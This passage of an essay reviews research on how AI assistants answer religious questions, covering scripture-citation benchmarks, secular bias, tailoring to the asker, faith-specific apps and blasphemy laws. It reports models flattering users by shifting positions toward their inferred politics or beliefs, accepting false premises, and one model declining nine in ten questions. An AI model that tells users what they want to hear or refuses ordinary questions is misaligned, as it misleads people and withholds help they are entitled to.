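But the benchmark doesn't follow the organisation's own proposal to use the consensus of adherents as the standard. Roughly half of the world's Christians are Catholic, so by that standard an answer about the gospel that most Catholics would endorse ought to score at least as well as a Protestant one. Yet the top band is for answers that match Protestant creeds. Jehovah's Witnesses call themselves Christians and reject the Nicene account of the Trinity, so an accurate statement of their beliefs would presumably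 score below 65. Someone has to decide who counts as an adherent before anyone can find the consensus, and seven scholars made that decision for this benchmark.

### Divided believers and interested ones

The proposal works best when a user wants to know what a community believes and the community mostly agrees, but many communities don't. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues) gives the example of a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Muhammad once said such a prayer for the ruler of Ethiopia. The Hanafi and Maliki schools of Sunni law treat this as a privilege of the Prophet and don't prescribe the prayer for others, while the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools do prescribe it. Sunnis regard all four schools as legitimate, so an assistant has no consensus to report even on a question as undramatic as this, let alone on verse 9:5.

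Sunni jurists treat consensus as a source of law but have disagreed about whose agreement counts. Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, gave special weight to the practice of the people of Medina, while others required the agreement of qualified scholars everywhere. An assistant told to follow "the consensus of Muslims" would have to take a side in that disagreement.

A community may also agree on an account because it clears the community of blame. After the Mormon militia's massacre of migrants at Mountain Meadows in 1857, the men responsible blamed the local Paiute people, and many Latter-day Saints believed some version of that story for generations. An assistant answering from the consensus of adherents in 1900 would have repeated a false accusation against the Paiutes. In 2008 three Latter-day Saint historians published *Massacre at Mountain Meadows*, which used the church's archives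 and held local Mormon leaders responsible. Although these historians were insiders, their conclusions deserve trust because other historians could check the documents.

An assistant should be equally suspicious of a religion's opponents, who have an interest in seeing it found guilty. For questions about guilt, then, the assistant should prefer evidence that people on both sides can inspect. It can still report how a community remembers the event, which matters to anyone who wants to understand that community.

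### When a model invents a consensus

Everything so far assumes that the assistant correctly reports what scholars agree on. It may not, because a statement can be common in a model's training text without being what specialists think. The Gospel Coalition complains that language models mistake "the common for the true and the frequent for the valid".

DeepSeek came first in a contest of theological reliability, but the answer the evaluators liked best misdescribes the state of scholarship. Asked whether Jesus rose from the dead, DeepSeek replied that believers consider the resurrection a fact and that "many scholars, regardless of their personal interpretation" consider it highly probable. Many Christian scholars do, but the phrase about personal interpretation implies that the scholars' own faith makes no difference. Historians who aren't already Christians seldom reach that conclusion.

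Holm, in *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, found a similar problem in a small test of four systems on three questions. One was whether Islamic law lets non-Muslims drink alcohol in a Muslim-majority country. DeepSeek answered no and called the prohibition universal across the major schools. ChatGPT answered yes, under certain conditions. Both cited the same medieval law book. Holm marked DeepSeek down for leaving out contrary opinions and ChatGPT for missing dissent within the Hanafi school. Usul.ai, a specialist tool that searches a library of Islamic texts before answering, scored highest overall, with 8 out of 9 points. DeepSeek got 6, ChatGPT 4 and Mistral's Le Chat 2.

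Those totals are only suggestive, because one person graded a single answer to each question. The grader may also have made a mistake. Holm penalised ChatGPT for tracing the saying "Seek knowledge even unto China", which scholars do not accept as a genuine hadith, to a medieval *History of Baghdad*. But the twentieth-century hadith scholar al-Albani lists that history among the books that record the saying, so ChatGPT seems to have been at least partly right.

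A model can also imply a consensus by giving one school's ruling as the answer. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 800 multiple-choice questions in which all four options were correct, one for each Sunni school. A model with no preference would choose each school about 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came close to that, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time. The paper reports that only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a statistically significant preference after a correction for testing 26 models. But if GPT-5.1 answered all 800 questions, it gave about 85 more Hanbali answers than expected, which is far beyond chance, so the paper's claim can't be right. Either way, a user who asked "What is the ruling?" would see only one school's answer and might well take it as the position of Islam as a whole.

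### Can models quote scripture and religious law correctly?

By early 2026, the best models could answer questions about the text of the Quran very accurately. Abdelaal and colleagues asked 2,013 questions in Arabic, such as which chapter a verse comes from or what a numbered verse says. Some were trick questions that asked for a verse beyond the end of a chapter. Gemini 3 Flash got 99.3% right and GPT-5 got 98.0%, but Llama 4 Scout got 43.3%, where guessing would have given 25%. An organisation that chooses a small or cheap model for a religious app could therefore get far lower accuracy than the best models' scores suggest.

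Picking the right answer from four options is easier than quoting a verse from memory. Citing a real verse for something it doesn't say is a separate mistake. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) describes a reply by Fanar, an Arabic-focused model, that cited verse 2:282 for a claim it didn't support. The verse is about witnesses to financial dealings, and the link beside the citation led to 65:2. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found wholly invented material less often than incomplete references, such as a hadith cited without a book or number. An incomplete reference may be accurate, but the user can't easily check it.

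Appearance might also mislead models. *Visual Sanad* (2026) sets out a test in which a model sees an image of a genuine Quranic quotation with a verse number and has to decide whether the two match. Some of the mismatched images have decorative borders or a heading that suggests an Islamic authority has verified them. People share such images online, so models could realistically be fooled this way.

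The strongest models did worse on hadith than on the Quran, though most of the weaker ones did better. When Abdelaal and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to grade hadith as authentic, good, weak or fabricated, it scored 82.9%, its lowest score on any hadith task. Its accuracy in actual use may be lower, because the researchers used lines of Arabic poetry as the fabricated hadith. Poetry is presumably easier to spot than the convincing forgeries users are likely to bring.

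Even the best models seem to have more trouble with religious law. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) uses 718 test items drawn from 38 legal texts across seven schools, four Sunni and three Shia. GPT-5 did best of the nine models tested, with 67.65% of its answers correct and 21.25% containing what the researchers counted as hallucinations.

The finding most relevant to questions about violence is that six of the nine models accepted misleading assumptions more than 40% of the time, and the worst did so 86% of the time. In one example, a question stated that the jurist Abu Hanifa required eight conditions for a type of advance-purchase contract and asked for a list. He required six, but Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. A user who asks "Why do all the schools of Islamic law require killing unbelievers?" may not know that the premise is false, and a model with the same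 weakness may answer as if it were true.

These results probably understate how well models do in everyday use. Many questions were about what a particular page of a particular book says, and the models couldn't look anything up. The scoring counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, whether it was a simple slip or an invented ruling. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are likely to do better. Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that models did better on complex reasoning than on listing exact conditions, but one of the complex tasks seems to have had only five questions, since every score on it is a multiple of 20%.

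One remedy is to let a model say that it doesn't know. Atif and colleagues warned three older models that a wrong answer would do serious harm and told them to admit any doubt. Gemini 2.0 Flash then declined 90% of the Arabic questions and got only 1% wrong, but GPT-4o declined none of the English questions and got about 45% wrong. A model that answers only one question in ten is safe but not much use. Searching reliable texts first, as Usul.ai does, seems a better remedy, because the user gets an answer and a source to check.

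### Does relying on scholars make an assistant secular?

*JaleesBench* (2026) separates what a model knows about a religion from whether it brings the religion up, and both from the moral character it shows. People who complain about secular bias often confuse the first two.

Most of the evidence for secular bias concerns models leaving religion out of their answers. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports Wingate and colleagues' results by subject. People expected religion in 59% of answers about grief, but models mentioned it in 16%. For ethical questions, such as whether to lie to friends, the figures were 45% and 5%. Non-religious respondents also gave religion moderate scores for relevance. Wingate and colleagues write that "Secularism is not necessarily neutrality". Justice Potter Stewart, the only dissenter in the Schempp case, made a similar point in 1963 when he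 warned that keeping religious exercises out of schools could look like setting up a "religion of secularism".

Lincoln's question about who is speaking applies here too. Deseret News (2026) lists the four universities behind the research as Baptist, Latter-day Saint, Catholic and Jewish. Their consortium, CEFE-AI, says it isn't trying to convert anyone or to be the arbiter of a "single truth". The affiliations don't make the figures wrong, but a secular, Muslim or Hindu university might have chosen different questions.

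An assistant that relies on scholarly consensus about scripture may be accused of secular bias. Most historians date the core of Deuteronomy to about the seventh century BCE, partly because its curses closely resemble those in an Assyrian treaty of 672 BCE. Many Orthodox Jews and evangelical Christians believe that Moses wrote it centuries earlier. If an assistant says flatly that "Deuteronomy was written in the seventh century BCE", a believer may take this to mean that God never spoke to Moses.

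Historians haven't shown that God didn't reveal Deuteronomy, because they don't use revelation as an explanation. That rule is sensible, since nobody can test whether God dictated a law. Their evidence still matters to believers, who have to explain why the book resembles an Assyrian treaty. An assistant can be fair to both historians and believers by naming the method: "Historians, who work without assuming revelation, mostly date the core of Deuteronomy to the seventh century BCE. Many Jews and Christians believe that Moses wrote it." It should be just as explicit about method when asked where the Quran came from.

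## Should the answer change with the asker, the language or the country?

A rabbi and an archaeologist can both accept the same explanation of how historians date Deuteronomy, but they may want different things from the rest of the reply. An assistant can reasonably adjust how much background it assumes, its tone and vocabulary, and which tradition's sources it cites first, but it shouldn't change the facts or the standard it applies. If it gives a Christian the historical setting of the Bible's harsh commands, it should do the same for the Quran's when that Christian asks about Islam.

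### One question, four askers

No matter who asks, a reply to "Does the Quran tell Muslims to kill unbelievers?" needs to cover the order in verse 9:5, the limits on it, and the disagreement among Muslims about whether it still applies.

A Muslim who has begun to doubt her faith may want to know whether she can stay in it honestly. The assistant can be gentle, start with Muslim sources, and explain how al-Tabari and Fazlur Rahman limited the scope of verses about fighting. But it shouldn't leave out the jurists who read Quran 9:5 as a general order to fight. If it does, she will probably come across them later, perhaps on a hostile website, and conclude that the assistant hid them.

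A former Muslim may know the verse by heart and want to hear that Islam is evil. The assistant can skip introducing the verse and take what he went through seriously, without agreeing that Islam is evil. Whether he or a believer asks about people who leave Islam, the assistant should say that most classical jurists prescribed death for them, mainly on the basis of hadith.

For a ten-year-old, the reply could be: "One verse, from a time of war about 1,400 years ago, tells Muslims to kill people who worshipped idols. The next verse says to protect any of them who ask for safety. Muslims disagree about whether the order was only for that time, and almost no Muslims ever attack anyone." The reply leaves out abrogation and the names of jurists. "No, Islam teaches kindness" would be simpler, but the child would later have to unlearn it.

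A woman threatened by militants first needs safety advice, such as whom to contact and how to keep the messages as evidence. The assistant can then explain why militants cite the verse and which limits on killing civilians they ignore. Telling her that she has nothing to fear because Islam is peaceful could get her killed.

If the four askers compared their replies, they should find different lengths and tones but no contradictions, and none of them should feel misled after learning what the others were told.

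### When tailoring becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for it. The user expresses or implies a belief, the model moves towards that belief, and the reply becomes less accurate or independent, or fails to correct a mistake. Warmth alone doesn't meet these conditions, so an assistant can comfort the doubting Muslim without being sycophantic. It would be sycophantic to tell her, falsely, that no jurist ever read 9:5 as a general order.

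*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that how easily a model changes its answer under pressure depends partly on how confident it was in that answer. A user may therefore find it easier to talk a model out of a correct statement about the *Mahavamsa* than one about the Book of Joshua, which appears far more often in training text. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when a prompt contained both the user's belief and a contrary claim from an apparently reliable source, models agreed with the source more often. This is some reason to have an assistant look up a passage before discussing it.

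The most thorough recent test of whether answers change with the user's identity is about politics. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six systems. A scripted user first revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 took positions and moved them towards each user's. Gemma 4 declined to take a position with anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though it didn't shift its views to suit them. Grok 4.3 accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user the same firm answer.

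If religion works the same way, the answer to "Does 1 Samuel 15 contain an order to kill infants?" probably won't change with the asker, because the question has a clear answer, but the answer to "Is 1 Samuel an immoral book?" probably will. Averages could hide the problem. If testers rate how violent an assistant makes the Quran sound from 0 to 10, an assistant that scores 2 with Muslims and 8 with critics averages 5, the same as one that scores 5 with everybody. Paired prompts that differ only in the scripture won't reveal the problem either, so testers also need to vary who seems to be asking. Timoneda notes that neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's published method for testing even-handedness specifies how to treat a user whose politics the model has inferred.

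Testers would also need to separate the effect of a user's stated identity from that of their stated opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, both, or neither. Models that shifted readily in response to one didn't necessarily shift in response to the other. So a model whose answer stays the same when a user says "I think the Quran is peaceful" might still change its answer when the user says "I'm a Muslim".

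The asker's stated religion can affect the answer even to an unrelated request. In an example from *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), a parent asked Qwen3-235B for a short message offering to run a children's coding workshop. When the parent was Christian, the model suggested an interactive story about the Good Samaritan. Hindu, Muslim and Jewish parents got ordinary coding projects. The suggestion is harmless, but the parent hadn't asked for a religious theme, and one example doesn't show how often this happens.

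Some developers may be encouraging assistants to tailor answers to the user's religion. *LUCid* (2026), a test of how well assistants personalise their replies, uses a model judge to check whether a reply fits the likely values of someone of the user's religion. This is reasonable for a dinner menu, but the judge also marks down replies that conflict meaningfully with those values, and an accurate account of 1 Samuel 15 might do so. Assistants may also be able to infer a user's religion without being told. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models guessed people's political views from past conversations, and people tended to rate the guesses as somewhat or very accurate.

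### When the answer should depend on the user's faith

"May I skip Friday prayers for a work meeting?" has a different answer for a Sunni man than for a Buddhist. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 555 personal dilemmas like this one, drawn from seven religious traditions and a secular one. It scored advice from −1 (against the user's own tradition) to +1 (what a wise adherent would endorse). For Catholic and Sunni users, the average was −0.03 when the model didn't know their faith, +0.40 when a single line identified them as practising, and +0.71 when the model had a one-page guide to their tradition. Two language models scored the advice, and one of them was also among the five tested.

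The simulated user pushed back after each first answer. In one case, a Catholic had to make medical decisions for a dying father in a place that allowed assisted dying. GPT-5.6 Terra explained that the Church rejects assisted dying and described palliative care as the faithful alternative. The user then asked the model to set the faith aside and give the sensible answer. It switched to secular medical ethics and gave great weight to the father's own choice, and its score fell from +1 to −1.

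That score seems too harsh. The user had asked for a different framework, and the model didn't retract its earlier statements about Catholic teaching. Claiming that the Church permits assisted dying after all would have been sycophantic. Kadous and colleagues measure whether advice upholds a faith, which a believer can reasonably want. But their dilemmas deliberately exclude questions about doctrine, so a model could do well on them and still be unreliable about what a scripture contains.

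### Do language and location change the answer?

Models can also infer a user's identity from the language of the question, sometimes wrongly. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) describes models that give the language more weight than what they know about the user, so a prompt in Spanish brings up Spanish culture even when the user is from elsewhere. An Egyptian Christian who asks in Arabic about Abraham's sacrifice might likewise get the Islamic account, in which most Muslims take the son to be Ishmael, not Isaac. The language can also make models less likely to distinguish between countries. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions in Arabic, compared with 46.5% in English.

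The best models seem fairly consistent across European languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models in German, French, Italian and Romansh how they would vote in Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 97.9% of the time, but a Mistral model did so only 50% of the time. Refusals can vary more. Timoneda cites a 2025 study in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian, but 19% when asked in English.

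A project at the University of Education Karlsruhe is testing how language affects AI answers to questions about the Quran. *Prompting the Qur’an* (Aslandur, 2025) describes four questions on each of five themes: God, humanity, action, knowledge and the hereafter. The researchers asked each question in English, German and Turkish, both in plain words and in technical Arabic terms, which makes 120 combinations. They ran about 500 prompts, each in a fresh private chat, and experts classified the answers.

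So far the project has published only overall tendencies, not comparisons between languages or prompt styles. The answers were mostly analytical and usually sounded definite. They often cited the Quran but seldom hadith, which is odd because the most common interpretations were rational ones and traditional ones based on hadith. Some users may be getting a traditional reading without being shown the hadith behind it.

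A pilot study backed by the Bible Society, a British charity, varied the user's apparent location. *AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias* (Kurlberg, Schwáb and colleagues, 2026) examined four Bible apps, and Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* adds ChatGPT to the list. The researchers asked six questions, three on biblical theology and three on particular verses. According to Church Times' *Bible Society backs testing of chatbots on scripture* (2026), they made themselves appear to be in another country to avoid a Western bias. They graded the answers on criteria including attention to the author's intent and application to the reader's life.

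The chatbots leaned towards conservative evangelical theology. They often presented one interpretation as definitive and seldom mentioned sacramental or historical readings. Rees Green reports in *Chatbots have ‘evangelical’ bias, says Bible Society* that BibleGPT was trained on evangelical Bible studies, so the lean may come partly from operators' choices. The published summaries don't say whether location made any difference. One question, "What does Exodus 3-4 mean in my context?", seems to call for a local answer, since a reader in Lagos and one in Leeds may apply the story of Moses differently. Giving both the same American evangelical answer would be consistent but not very helpful. The test used only six questions, so it can't show how these chatbots would handle the massacres in Joshua.

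For *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, the study that found many incomplete references, participants in Australia and the United Kingdom asked six systems the same questions about Islam. It reports that the answers meant much the same in both countries, but that the references and the level of detail varied. The variation could come from location, or simply from asking twice, since chatbots often change their wording and sources when a question is repeated.

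Medical professionals disagree about whether answers should stay the same across languages. In a survey reported by *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), 57% of those in the United States preferred answers that adapt, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. Some of that disagreement might disappear if the survey had separate questions about facts and presentation, since a doctor can want local examples and emergency numbers but still want the correct dose to be the same in every language.

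### Assistants built for one faith

Believers can already choose assistants that answer from within their tradition. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026) lists more than a dozen for Muslims, including WisQu for the Shia community, QuranGPT for questions about the Quran, and a chatbot from the United Arab Emirates' fatwa council that relies on a fixed set of approved texts. An operator may build such a product, just as it may switch off balanced perspectives for a debating tool, and a Catholic using a Catholic app doesn't need other religions' views on confession.

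The user must be able to tell that the assistant is a machine and whose teaching it follows. "Muslim" is often too broad a label, and Ahmad recommends naming the school of law and the source of each ruling. "Protestant" is also too broad. When Kadous and colleagues had a model answer 50 pastoral questions using the texts of seven Protestant traditions, the advice was the same on 78% and differed in substance on 16%. The use of force was one of the main subjects of disagreement. An app that gives "the Protestant view" of war would leave out either the Anabaptists, who are mostly pacifists, or nearly all other Protestants.

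Chatbots that speak as a sacred figure make this much harder to see. One that says "I forbid this" instead of "Catholic teaching forbids this" doesn't tell the user where the claim comes from. North-West University's *The new artificial intelligence gospel* describes how the philosopher Anné Verhoef tested five chatbots that speak in the first person as Jesus. According to *Study warns AI Jesus chatbots often give unbiblical answers*, two of the five were vague about whether hell exists, and Verhoef expects such products to drift towards whatever theology is most popular. Personalisation could have a similar effect on a single user. Ahmad warns that a chatbot that learns a believer's preferences may stop showing them other views their own tradition considers legitimate.

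A faith-specific assistant may present doctrine as doctrine and needn't volunteer every embarrassing fact, but it shouldn't deny such facts when a user asks. A prayer app, for example, has no reason to bring up massacres. A Buddhist temple's assistant can say that the monks who excuse killing in the *Mahavamsa* contradicted the Buddha, but it shouldn't claim that no Buddhist text excuses killing. A Latter-day Saint assistant shouldn't blame the Paiutes for the massacre at Mountain Meadows, and an atheist organisation's assistant shouldn't deny that the Soviet state executed priests.

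Some religious doctrines are also claims about history, such as that Moses wrote Deuteronomy. A church's app can state them without mentioning historians, as a preacher may, if it attributes them: "Our church teaches that Moses wrote Deuteronomy." If the user then asks what historians think, the app should tell them or say that it doesn't cover the subject. It shouldn't claim that historians agree with the church. The user chose the church's theology, but probably didn't agree to be misinformed about what other people think.

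### Blasphemy laws and Grok in Turkey

Governments can also influence what an assistant says about religion. Pew Research Center's *Four-in-ten countries and territories worldwide had blasphemy laws in 2019* counted 79 of 198 countries and territories with such laws. Humanists International's *New report exposes the scale of blasphemy laws worldwide* (2025) gives at least 89 countries, with 57% of the world's population, while Humanists UK's *Most people worldwide live under blasphemy laws* (2025) puts the same report's count at 91. Baptist Standard's *Commission identifies 95 countries with blasphemy laws* reports the count by a US government commission on religious freedom.

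The totals depend partly on definitions, since Humanists International includes laws against hurting religious feelings that never mention blasphemy. The laws also vary widely. Pakistan's penal code allows a death sentence for insulting Muhammad, while a 2023 Danish law bans improper treatment of scriptures in public, such as burning them, which a chatbot can't do. The counts don't show how many of these laws a court would apply to an AI company. Defenders of blasphemy laws often argue that they prevent violence between communities.

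On 9 July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of the content that xAI's chatbot Grok had posted on X. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities cited insults to President Erdogan, to Atatürk, who founded the republic, and to religious values. Turkish law punishes such insults with up to four years in prison. The prosecutor's statement, quoted in Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses*, also names "our Prophet". The authorities had identified about 50 posts.

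Bianet describes the order as a nationwide ban on Grok, but a minister said Turkey hadn't yet blocked it completely, and it still worked there afterwards. xAI said it was removing inappropriate posts and had acted against hate speech, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). xAI may not have been responding to the court, because Grok was also being criticized that week for praising Hitler.

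The case is weak evidence of how a court would treat a sober answer about scripture. News reports describe the posts as vulgar, and two of the three stated grounds concerned politicians. Grok also posts in public, where prosecutors can see its answers, while most assistants reply in private. A new Turkish law from the same period is more relevant. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, reports that the law lets the state's religious affairs authority ban Quran translations, including online ones, that the authority considers contrary to the basic characteristics of Islam. An assistant that translates verse 9:5 for a Turkish user could conceivably fall under that law.

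### Complying without changing the account

A company has good reasons to obey local law. If it doesn't, its employees may face prison, and if a government blocks the assistant, users also lose its help with homework and medical questions. Users lose almost nothing when the assistant leaves out vulgar insults, but they lose more if it stops discussing whether 9:5 still applies. If it tells them that it is withholding something because of local law, they can look elsewhere.

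Changing the account is worse. Suppose an assistant tells a student in Berlin that Quran 9:5 is an order to kill idolaters, and tells one in Ankara that it concerns only a spiritual struggle. The student in Ankara has no reason to suspect anything is missing. She may repeat the claim to a friend in Berlin, who will think she is ignorant or lying. The company would also have let a government choose the interpretation that the assistant presents as its own knowledge.

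Giving everyone the same reply isn't a complete solution either. If a developer did this by obeying every country's law at once, a single court could remove a verse from everyone's answers. It is better to withhold material only in the countries that require it, and to tell users there that something is missing. If a government forbids even that notice, the assistant can still say "I can't discuss that here" without giving a reason. If a government insists on a false answer, the developer should stop answering such questions in that country.

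Any restriction should also depend on where the user is, not on the language they write in. Millions of people speak Turkish outside Turkey, and a Turkish speaker in Berlin should get the same account of 9:5 as a German speaker there.
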